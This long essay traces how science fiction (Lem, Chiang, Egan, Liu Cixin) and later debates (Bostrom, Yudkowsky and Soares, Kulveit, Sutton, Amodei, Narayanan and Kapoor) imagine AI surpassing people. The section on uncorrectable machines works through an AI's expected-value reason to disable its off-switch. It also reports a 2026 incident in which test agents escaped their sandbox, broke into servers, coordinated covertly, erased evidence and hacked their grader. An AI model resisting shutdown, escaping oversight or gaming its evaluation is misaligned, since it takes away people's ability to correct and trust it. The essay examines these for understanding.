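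In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a work of non-fiction, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem predicted that science would eventually need more scientists than a civilisation could supply. The number of scientists had been growing exponentially. If one person in a thousand is a scientist, the number doubles every 15 years and the population stays constant, everyone will be a scientist within ten doublings, or 150 years. Lem thought that a civilisation would then have to abandon whole areas of research unless it found another way to handle information.

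One way was an "intelligence amplifier", an idea Lem took from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Ashby thought a machine could multiply a person's ability to select good answers, as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. Lem expected the amplifier to be a black box, which people would use without knowing how it worked. He didn't find this strange, since everyone already uses a brain that way. He worried more about letting a black box run a society, because citizens would see its results but not how it achieved them.

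Later in the book he suggested breeding theories as farmers breed animals. The theories that fitted nature best would survive, and no scientist would have to think of them. Engineers now do something roughly similar when they adjust a neural network until it predicts well, often without being able to explain what it has learned.

Lem presented a machine's point of view in *Golem XIV*, which he began publishing in 1973 and completed in 1981. It consists mostly of lectures by a supercomputer that the American army built to plan wars. Golem finds strategy trivial beside philosophy and recommends universal disarmament, so the army hands it over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

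In its first lecture, Golem tells people that evolution never aimed to produce them. It says that bodies are only a means of passing on genes and that intelligence is a by-product. Golem also claims that evolution's work got worse over time, because an alga lives directly on sunlight while an eagle has to hunt. The point about genes resembles what some biologists argued in the 1970s. The point about algae is weaker, since they store only a few per cent of the light that reaches them, while an ordinary solar panel converts about 20 per cent. Golem also says that people will eventually have to choose between staying human and becoming much more intelligent.

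The last lecture covers Golem's own limits and describes levels of intelligence separated by "zones of silence", which a mind can cross only by rebuilding itself, without knowing whether it will survive. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, has already stopped communicating with people. Golem eventually falls silent too, and nobody at MIT can tell whether it has reached a higher level or broken down. Lem gives no evidence that such levels exist, but he is right that people might not be able to distinguish a mind far above them from one that has stopped working.

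### Scientists who only interpret

The American writer Ted Chiang left the superior minds out of his story. Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* records that it appeared in *Nature* on 1 June 2000 as "Catching Crumbs from the Table", and that Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" two years later. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal and has no characters. Genetically modified "metahumans" make all the discoveries and share them from brain to brain. Nobody has sent the journal any original research for 25 years.

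Human scientists have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts. Some study translations of metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart. A third group observes metahuman experiments from a distance, including a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert that produces puzzling neutrinos. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the blog 4gravitons, says this kind of science seems oddly familiar.

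Chiang is most convincing about families, because he can foresee the choice parents would face without knowing how metahumans think. Parents can still have a metahuman child through gene therapy, but almost none do. A child who joins the metahumans' network soon becomes incomprehensible to her parents, and one kept off it grows up badly deprived.

The editorial ends by defending human research, which might find a treatment that lets adults raise their intelligence step by step. It adds that people no cleverer than its readers invented the technology that produced metahumans. However, Chiang doesn't explain why people can't do original research, so he imagines a limit on human thought without arguing that it exists.

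Mathematicians were briefly in a similar position to Chiang's scientists in November 2026, when The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* described the Riemann proof as "beyond human comprehension, for now". But the mathematicians could use AI to help explain the proof, while the metahumans give Chiang's scientists little help.

### Egan's very large notebook

The Australian writer Greg Egan doubts that any higher kind of intelligence exists. In metamagician3000's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he discusses how discoveries beginning with Copernicus have made humans seem less special. He thinks this process has a limit, because people have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that can reason abstractly.

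Egan compares two computers he owned, a 1988 Amiga and a 2008 iMac. The Amiga was much slower and had less memory, but a patient user could make it do any calculation the iMac could. He believes that people with enough patience "and a very large notebook" could likewise understand whatever an older civilisation had to tell them.

This is close to Deutsch's view and has the same weaknesses, but Egan makes an important exception for speed. The Amiga could not respond to outside events as quickly as the iMac. A person might understand a financial crash or a battle only years after much faster minds had decided how it ended. Two minds that can understand the same things can therefore have very unequal power.

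Critics find it suspicious that the highest kind of intelligence should be the same kind that apes needed to start farming. Egan could reply that this is no coincidence, because abstract reasoning made both farming and science possible. But this wouldn't show that abstract reasoning is the highest kind of intelligence.

Egan's novel *Incandescence* (2008) gives his view some real support. Its characters are small creatures who live inside a rock orbiting a collapsed star. They can't see the sky, yet they work out much of Einstein's theory of gravity from experiments with moving and falling stones. One of the clues available to them is how weight varies inside the rock. Things float at the centre. An object closer to the star or farther from it is pulled away from the centre, while an object above or below the plane of the orbit is pulled back towards it. In Newton's theory, the first pull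 is three times as strong as the second at the same distance from the centre. In Einstein's theory, for a star that doesn't spin, the ratio is

3 × (1 − R/r),

where r is the size of the orbit and R is the radius of a black hole with the star's mass. If r is four times R, the ratio is 2¼. The creatures could therefore find out that Newton's theory was wrong by weighing stones.

The physics is sound, so the novel shows that creatures with simple tools and no astronomy could collect enough evidence for a very unfamiliar theory, but not that they would think of it. Egan already knew the theory, so he could give his characters the right experiments and ideas.

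### Liu's poet and his god

Liu Cixin worked as an engineer at a power station in Shanxi and published his first stories in 1999, according to Yang and Zhu's *Sci-fi author finds productive forces a 'shocking leap'* (2024). He also wrote a program called the Electronic Poet, which Delo's *Kitajska bo z znanstveno fantastiko spreminjala prihodnost* describes as the first Chinese poetry generator.

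In Liu Cixin's story "The Poetry Cloud" (2003), dinosaurs from space have conquered the Earth and breed people for food. The dinosaurs present one of these people, a poet named Yi Yi, to an alien with godlike technology. The alien finds people disgusting but is intrigued by their poems. Yi Yi says that no technology could surpass Li Bai, a great poet of the eighth century. The alien takes a human body, calls itself Li Bai and fails to write anything as good as Li Bai's poems. It then dismantles the solar system to build a memory that will hold every poem that anyone could write in the classical Chinese forms. The best possible poem must be in there, but the alien can't find it, because it can't write a program that recognises good poetry.

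The alien's plan to store every possible poem would not work even as engineering. One of the shortest classical forms has 20 characters. With 3,500 common characters to choose from, there are 3,500²⁰ possible poems, or about 10⁷¹, while the solar system contains only about 10⁵⁷ atoms. The alien doesn't need to store the poems, since a few lines of code could generate them in order, but it has no way to choose among them. Picking one takes about 235 bits of information, and a poet's achievement is to supply the right bits.

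This is a good argument that listing every possibility is not the same as creating something, but it does not show that machines can't write good poetry. AlphaGo played Go without listing every possible game, because its networks had learned which moves were worth considering. Language models have similarly learned which words people are likely to write next. Huang (2024), in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, finds a range of outlooks in Liu's stories about aliens, from scientific objectivity to literary subjectivity. Liu takes both seriously in "The Poetry Cloud", where the alien has written the greatest poem in the universe but will never read it.

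### The civilisation that forgot

"Taking Care of God" (2005) is closer to present worries about AI. Two billion frail old people arrive in spaceships and ask humanity to look after them. Their civilisation created life on Earth billions of years ago, so people call them gods. Machines met all their needs for so long that the gods lost interest in science and forgot how the machines worked. Now the ships are wearing out, and nobody on board can repair them.

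Families take the gods in because governments expect advanced technology in return. The gods hand over their scientific records, but human scientists are too far behind to use them. The families soon start treating their guests as a burden, and the gods eventually leave.

In this story, people have a correct description of an advanced technology but can't use it, while the gods have used the technology for ages without understanding it. Neither problem requires a limit built into the mind. The gods' ancestors understood the machines, and the knowledge disappeared because nobody needed it. Liu's argument is plausible, but it leaves out that some people study things nobody needs them to know. For example, people still study chess, even though computers have been able to beat the best players for decades.

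Before leaving, the gods reveal that they also created life on other planets like Earth. Settlers from one of these planets arrive in a sequel, which English translators have called both "The Wages of Humanity" and "For the Benefit of Mankind". On the settlers' home planet, companies began selling a treatment that put knowledge directly into the brain and raised intelligence. Only the rich could afford it. In time the rich differed from the poor as much as the poor differed from dogs, and the two groups were no longer one species. The most able then won every competition for wealth, until one person owned the whole planet, including the air, and everyone else had to leave.

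In Liu's story, the species splits because the treatment stays expensive and machines enforce property rights without exception. If the treatment had become cheaper, as computers did, or if a government had provided it to everyone, the split might not have happened. The story is therefore a warning about who gets to exceed human limits first, and it would apply to AI as well as to brain treatments.

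### Sophons and locusts

In *The Three-Body Problem* (2006), aliens from the planet Trisolaris send a fleet to conquer the Earth. The fleet will take about 450 years to arrive. Human progress has been accelerating. The move from hunting to farming took about 100,000 years, while the move from industry to atomic power took about 200. The Trisolarans fear that humans will have overtaken them by the time the fleet arrives.

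The Trisolarans decide to stop human physics from advancing. They unfold a proton from its many hidden dimensions into a vast flat sheet, etch circuits on it and fold it up again. The result is a sophon, a computer the size of a proton that travels at almost the speed of light. Sophons enter the particle accelerators on Earth and disrupt the collisions, so physicists get meaningless results. People can still improve the technology they have, but they can't discover new fundamental laws.

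Real physics allows neither the unfolding nor the instant messages that the sophons send home. But the plan works in the novel because even brilliant physicists need data. The obstacle is missing evidence, so the sophons don't impose a cognitive limit. Kelly makes the same point about the need for experiments when he criticises "thinkism".

Wu (2024), in *“三体文明”的两个特点及其对科学发展的启示*, treats the Trisolarans as a thought experiment. They share thoughts directly, without putting them into language, and Wu argues that this is connected to their advanced technology. Direct communication would remove one of the three limits that Griffiths thinks shaped human intelligence. The Trisolarans' advantage over people may therefore come partly from better communication rather than from better individual minds.

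At the end of the book, the Trisolarans tell people that they are bugs. Two physicists despair, so a policeman takes them to see a swarm of locusts. He says the gap between people and locusts is larger than the gap between Trisolarans and people, yet people have never managed to wipe the locusts out. He is arguing that a species can be far surpassed and still survive, but the extinction of the Rocky Mountain locust weakens his argument. In the 1870s it formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded in North America, and by the early twentieth century it was extinct. Farmers probably destroyed it by accident when they ploughed and grazed the valleys where it laid its eggs.

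### Incompetence as a barrier

In an interview reported in July 2023 in AFPBB News' *「人間の無能こそが人類最後の防壁かも」中国SF作家・劉慈欣氏がChatGPTを語る*, Liu said AI was unlikely to destroy people by violence. He was more concerned that technology would make life so comfortable that civilisation lost its vitality. People might then disappear through their own choices alone, while AI did only what they had told it to do. The gods in his 2005 story had nearly disappeared this way.

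In the same interview he suggested that human incompetence might be the last barrier protecting people. He said people had taken about a century to bring AI to its present level, but AI calculates thousands of times faster than a brain and might need only half an hour or an hour to produce its next version. Liu thought this process would stall when people could no longer keep up with what it required of them. Vinge had described a similar possibility in 1993. The barrier lasts only as long as AI needs people to improve it, and AI has since taken over part of that work.

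That May, Liu had already told an interviewer that ChatGPT would not lead to AI ruling over people, Qu reported in the South China Morning Post. But he never thought human creativity was safe. According to HK01, he told a convention in 2023 that people console themselves by saying AI has no soul or feelings, but that human feelings also emerge from a complex network of cells. He expected human science fiction to survive as a minority art, like shadow puppetry. In *Humanity's quest must continue through creativity* (Yang, 2023), he named people's enjoyment of life as one thing machines can't replace.

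Other Chinese writers in Yang's report disagreed about what would remain for humans. Wang Jinkang thought people must learn to live with a more powerful intelligence that they can't control. He Xi wanted to keep AI away from decisions that involve serious sacrifice, such as whether someone is guilty of a crime. Tang Fei argued that writers create from an urge to survive, which AI lacks because it doesn't die. Her argument is about why people write, and it doesn't show that a machine without that urge must write worse.

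Liu's view became less reassuring as AI improved. In Global Times' *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity’s future with AI* (2024), he said that AI might eventually approach or surpass human intelligence, though he still called himself an optimist. Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025) reports that he had once agreed that AI merely recombines data, but now thought the gap between human and machine thinking was smaller than people assume.

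### The panel of March 2026

At the science-fiction conference in March 2026, the investor Mi Lei asked Liu whether handing mental work to AI was evolution or degeneration. Liu replied that the question would soon mean little. According to the transcript by 米 and colleagues, he expected people to give AI repetitive work first and important decisions later, until it ran most of society. He called this a road with no way back. If people asked for their power back, AI might well return it, but by then they might not want it and would no longer be able to use it. Even if people had kept their spirit of enterprise, it would do them little good in a world they no longer controlled.

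Liu's warning, unlike most warnings about losing control, doesn't depend on machines resisting being switched off. It is also easier to support with evidence. The Polish doctors who found fewer bowel growths when they worked without AI may be a small example of people losing a skill once a machine takes over. A society could guard against this by having some people keep practising, as airlines do by requiring pilots to train without the autopilot. That takes time and money, and the temptation to stop practising grows as the machines get more reliable.

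The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan was more hopeful. He thought people would still provide the curiosity and imagination, and would deal with the dangers once they had recognised them. When Zhou Hongyi asked Zhang whether AI was cleverer than him, Zhang said it was much stupider on questions he had designed himself, because he could judge the answers, but that it beat him on subjects he didn't know. He had seen AI bring steady progress in science, but no leap of imagination like Einstein's.

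Zhou replied that anyone who found AI stupid must be using it wrongly. He expected people to divide into those who can direct AI and those who become dependent on it, and he thought taste might be the most important human skill. But he also expected AI to produce more than people can check, and if it does, even those who direct it could lose control. He still wanted AI developed quickly for science, because he thought fundamental breakthroughs had stopped and civilisation might decline without them.

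Liu described two possible futures. In one, people fail to adapt to AI and face unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. In the other, they change how society distributes wealth, and most live in comfort without working. He said it was hard to judge which was more dangerous.

The novelist Chen Qiufan is less pessimistic about leaving decisions to AI. He told Life.ru in October 2026 that people would increasingly do so, as they had already left arithmetic to calculators and routes to satellite navigation. He said that every tool amputates something while it extends something else, and that what matters is how people use the time and attention it frees.

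### Joining what one cannot beat

In October 2025 Liu told an audience in Hong Kong that people have inherent intellectual and physical limits, and that AI might overcome these limits and spread human civilisation across the cosmos (HKUST, 2025). A year later he said in a People's Daily interview by Chen, in *Intelligenza Artificiale ed esplorazione spaziale*, that people evolved to survive in the wild, not to explore the universe, and would never expand into it with their present abilities. He added that AI might achieve humanity's highest aims, in a future that might not belong to humans but would still have meaning.

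Liu is probably right that machines are better suited to travel between the stars, but intelligence is only part of the reason. A trip to the nearest star would take roughly 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second. A machine could switch itself off for most of the journey, while people would need air and food for about 3,000 generations.

Liu also said that the usual story of the singularity, in which AI suddenly overtakes people and transforms society, might be too simple. In his view, people still had options, and brain-computer interfaces might advance alongside AI. "If we cannot beat it, we can join it," he said, according to Global Times.

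This is hard to reconcile with what he said in March, when he compared AI to an express train that doesn't stop. He said it would pass people in an instant and keep pulling away, so merging with it would add very little. The two remarks are compatible if merging works only before AI overtakes people. According to Global Times, he added that if AI crosses the singularity while people stay as they are, it becomes an alien, and survival becomes the first question.

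But in March Liu had said that the necessary technology barely existed. Merging minds would mean transmitting memories and thoughts, while existing implants pick up only commands, and scientists hardly know how the brain forms a memory. He thought brain-computer interfaces were far behind AI. In October he gave no reason to expect them to catch up, so the hope of joining AI is the weakest part of his position.

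Liu has been equally divided about uploading, or moving human minds into computers. HK01 reports that by May 2023 he had warned that it would be a disaster if people built convincing virtual worlds before they reached space, because they might never leave them. In March 2026 he said that if he were rewriting "The Wandering Earth", in which people use giant engines to push the planet to another star, he would have to consider the easier option of having them upload themselves into a small machine and escape in it. The same technology could then save people if the machine carried them away from danger, or trap them if it stayed on Earth.

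Liu has not explained what would give a future without humans its meaning. It might come from AI carrying on human aims, such as exploring the universe. But in September 2026, he said in Veja's *Cixin Liu, o autor futurista chinês que conquistou Barack Obama* that great books get their value from their writers' effort and suffering, and that art would lose much of its prestige if AI could produce complex works in seconds. By that standard, a machine's voyage to another galaxy might also be worth less than a human one. And if he was right in 2023 that only people's enjoyment of life is irreplaceable, a civilisation of machines could know far more than people ever did and still lack what he valued most.

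## What being surpassed would mean for civilisation, positions from 1965 to 2026

Liu Cixin thinks a future that no longer belongs to humans could still have meaning. Many other people who expect machines to surpass us disagree. Some fear that machines would kill everyone, and others fear that people would slowly lose their say in how society works. Among more hopeful writers, some expect AI to cure most diseases within a decade, while others expect it to change the world about as gradually as electricity did. These people differ in what they predict and also in what they think makes a future good.

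### A machine that nobody can correct

I. J. Good began his 1965 paper by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he also wanted it to be docile. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should have been "extinction", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

Bostrom's 2014 book explains why a superintelligence might not be docile. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, even making as many paper clips as possible. But machines with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help them achieve nearly any goal.

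Suppose a machine scores 100 for finishing its task and estimates a 5 per cent chance that people will switch it off first. If disabling the switch lowers its score by 1, doing so still raises its expected score by 4, whatever the task is. A machine that is uncertain what people want may do better by leaving the switch alone. Suppose it estimates that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 to people and a 20 per cent chance of harming them by 200. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. If people can recognise a bad plan and stop it, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analysed cases like this in 2016. Their solution works only if the machine aims to serve people and treats their judgement as reliable, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee either.

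Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and it may behave quite differently elsewhere. Evolution similarly favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. The book adds that developers would get only one try, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

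An incident made public in August 2026 supports part of this argument. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that they gained access to dozens of servers and improvised a messaging system to coordinate. They also tried to erase the evidence, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

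Nobody was hurt, and the agents seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than power. But as Bostrom predicted, they gained access and avoided oversight as a means to an ordinary goal. This makes it more plausible that a much more capable system would resist correction, though it doesn't show that such a system would kill everyone.

In January 2026 Amodei objected that pessimists assume an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that real models behave in much more varied ways. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of his essay, one participant replies that this is "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than a hidden assumption, because even a machine with complicated goals could pursue them ruthlessly. Amodei's evidence comes from systems that people can still correct, so it can't settle how a superintelligence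 would behave, but it counts against the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control even if every machine did what its owner asked. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests. Liu Cixin's "road with no way back" is a similar idea.

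Competition could bring this about even if most people opposed it and nobody chose it for the whole economy. Suppose companies that keep people in charge of every decision make up 99 per cent of an economy and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the other 1 per cent let AI decide and grow by 20 per cent a year. At those rates, the AI-run companies would catch up after about 30 years. However, that would give a government time to require human decision-makers in every company, if it could enforce the rule and foreign competitors didn't undermine it.

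Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence for Kulveit's view. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens, and political scientists have found that oil wealth often helps autocrats stay in power. Norway is an important exception. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of the money. Strong institutions can survive, then, after a government stops depending on its citizens' taxes.

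Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, yet democracies spend a lot on them because they vote. But votes matter only if officials and soldiers respect the result. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the parliament building. If machines replaced the soldiers, nobody could refuse such an order.

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could stop at many points, because people could use AI to see what was happening and defend their interests. Total disempowerment is therefore less likely than they may suggest. People could still plausibly lose some influence, because each step would look reasonable when they took it.

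### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing people. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would learn from us and then go their own way. He expected people to fade away, and thought little would be lost because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

Such a succession wouldn't require violence. If every couple had only one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. A population of 8 billion would fall to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

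Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward, gave a more systematic argument in a 2023 talk and in later interviews. He starts from four premises: humanity has no single authority that could decide the matter for everyone, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that either AI or technologically enhanced people will succeed humans as we know them, and he thinks people can choose to be proud of this.

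Sutton's premises don't make succession inevitable. Governments without a common authority agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have largely done so. AI is more valuable and harder to replace than those chemicals, so a similar agreement would be more difficult, but Sutton's argument holds only if such an agreement is impossible. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, just as death is inevitable and doctors still try to postpone it.

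Most parents hope their children will surpass them, but the comparison with children also leaves out that parents expect to live alongside their children for decades and know that their children have feelings. Bostrom imagined a civilisation with advanced technology and nobody conscious to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If Moravec's heirs were like this, they could remember every human life without feeling anything about it.

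Being conscious might not be enough either. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that losing even one human value could ruin the future. For example, minds that valued pleasure but never got bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. People today would also find some of their great-grandchildren's values strange, so defenders of succession can reasonably ask how much difference is too much. But they have no good answer on consciousness, because there is no agreed theory of how brains produce it, let alone a test for machines. Accepting succession now would mean risking the future on machines that might not be conscious.

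### From intelligence to power

Scenarios in which machines revolt against people, gradually displace them or succeed them all depend on the idea that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom supports this by comparing people with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on human actions than on their own.

This comparison is right about the outcome but simplifies the cause. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at judging quantities, space and causes, but were far better at learning from others. People also had modern brains long before they dominated the planet, and probably numbered only a few million around 12,000 years ago.

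What people have learned from one another matters at least as much as what each can work out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian desert, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare safely. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge.

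Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar lesson in *AI as Normal Technology*, according to two summaries of the essay. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, and they distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They say people today are already superintelligent compared with our ancestors, although our brains have hardly changed. They conclude that society should concentrate on limiting AI's power.

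This is good advice, but the human-ape comparison is less reassuring when applied to machines than they suggest. Our ancestors took so long to become powerful because they were few and had to build up knowledge over many generations. An AI system starts with much of what people have written, and engineers can make a million copies of it in far less time than it takes to raise a child. Today's agents can also use most software tools. A machine could therefore gain power much faster than early humans did, if it could get the money, equipment or access it needed.

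Companies and states provide another test, because they already know and do more than any individual. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a trading business, ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000 soldiers, but the British government later took away its territory and its army. People have usually kept some control over large organisations because these depend on people, who can strike, leak documents, refuse orders or vote.

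Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, rejects the comparison between corporations and superintelligence altogether. The comparison does have clear limits. A large group doesn't automatically think better than its best members. In 1999, Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a chess game in which they voted on each move with advice from strong young players. A company also can't copy its best engineer or make her think ten times faster.

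Intelligence doesn't guarantee power, since many brilliant people have no influence. It brings power when its owner can act on ideas, gather resources and work with others. As Narayanan and Kapoor propose, people can try to deny machines these opportunities. But people also have strong reasons to provide them, because an AI that can spend money and run software is more useful than one that only gives advice.

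### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that people could direct powerful AI towards human ends. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy would work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition. Even a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much research as 10 million people, slightly more than all the world's full-time researchers in 2018.

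Amodei didn't expect 10 million researchers to solve everything at once. He suggested that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He listed five things that limit these returns:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed.
- Researchers may lack the data they need, however clever they are.
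- Some systems, such as chaotic ones, are extremely hard to predict.
- Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change slow down new technology.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

He thought intelligence could eventually work around several of these limits, for example by designing better experiments. He predicted that AI would speed up biology at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

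A simple formula gives an idea of what this requires. If a share s of research time goes on work that AI can speed up by a factor f, research as a whole speeds up by

1/(1 − s + s/f).

If AI speeds up 90 per cent of research time by a factor of 100, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast. Amodei's prediction therefore requires AI to shorten at least 90 per cent of research time, including much of the time now spent on experiments and trials.

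His best argument that it could concerns a few methods that made much other research possible. Biologists found the DNA sequences called CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years. The delay was largely because nobody had the idea, so more good researchers might have shortened it. This example is stronger evidence for faster discovery than for faster medicine, because companies still have to test new treatments on patients.

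Other readers thought Amodei was too cautious. A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks were unavoidable. The discussion also suggests that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. This is possible, but someone would first have to build and test them.

A more serious problem is that the 2024 essay largely took human direction for granted. Amodei has since addressed this at length. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January warning that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

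By September he wanted AI companies to slow down. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a worldwide agreement.

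In November, Amodei (2026) added proposals for new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. He still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

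Amodei's company profits from AI, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. But Amodei's reasons deserve an answer whatever his motives. His plan makes sense only if a year or two of slower progress is enough to make AI controllable. He thinks that much time could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from today's models how alignment fails in a way they could not from the models of 2023, but nobody has yet shown that it would be enough.

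### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think both optimists and pessimists about AI overestimate how fast it will change society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

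They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, each of which has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more after rebuilding their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which took about 40 years. A hospital may similarly have to change its records, training and legal responsibilities before a very capable AI helps it much.

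Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first giving it perfect goals. Companies can monitor it, limit what it can access, install automatic shut-offs and check its work. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict advanced AI to a few companies, because doing so would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They have kept to their view since. Their *At a glance* lists essays from 2026 arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and that governments shouldn't skip the hard work of ordinary AI governance. In August they reported from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. This fits METR's finding that models have done worst where answers are hard to check.

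The history of electricity is a poor guide to AI companies' use of AI in their own research, because they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it first. If AI speeds up that research enough, it could become far more capable while most of the economy has barely changed. Slow adoption would then give institutions less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier technologies faces another difficulty. When engines replaced human muscles, people moved into mental work. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what people would move into once machines do the mental work as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would supervise AI, but this works only while people can tell good work from bad. They don't claim to know what comes after the period they describe. Their view is therefore most convincing for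 the next few years and for industries with many rules and physical constraints.

The two sides sometimes question each other's motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay under criticism is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. These suspicions may be justified, but they don't help predict what AI will do.

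### The political argument in the autumn of 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis brought these arguments into politics. On 22 November, shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. According to Mint, Elon Musk wrote the same day that it had already arrived.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's argument that proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than AI research, so AI models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research and to speed up biology, economics and weapons development. Wang thought the remaining obstacles were specialised know-how, experiments and "plumbing", his word for connecting AI to everything it needs.

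This reasoning treats difficulty as a single scale. Lean can check a proof line by line, but no program can determine which research project will matter in five years. Alpöge also chose the direction of the work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly argues that human researchers still set the agenda and have to interpret the results. Wang's remaining obstacles are the ones that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades to overcome. Wang may be right that AI will overcome them much faster, but a mathematical proof is weak evidence of this.

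Wang also warned against a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were, and that he called it lazy to treat its arrival as inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Wang answered critics by pointing out that Meta had delayed a model for months for safety reasons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

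Critics also accused Anthropic of planning to hand the future to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thought it more likely that the company had no plan, and reported that Amodei had replied at length. His *AI #195* lists the policy writer Dean Ball among the opponents of such a handover. In *AI #197*, he wrote that strong forces would push towards a handover once superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative looked even worse in some way. He concluded that developers without a good plan shouldn't build superintelligence.

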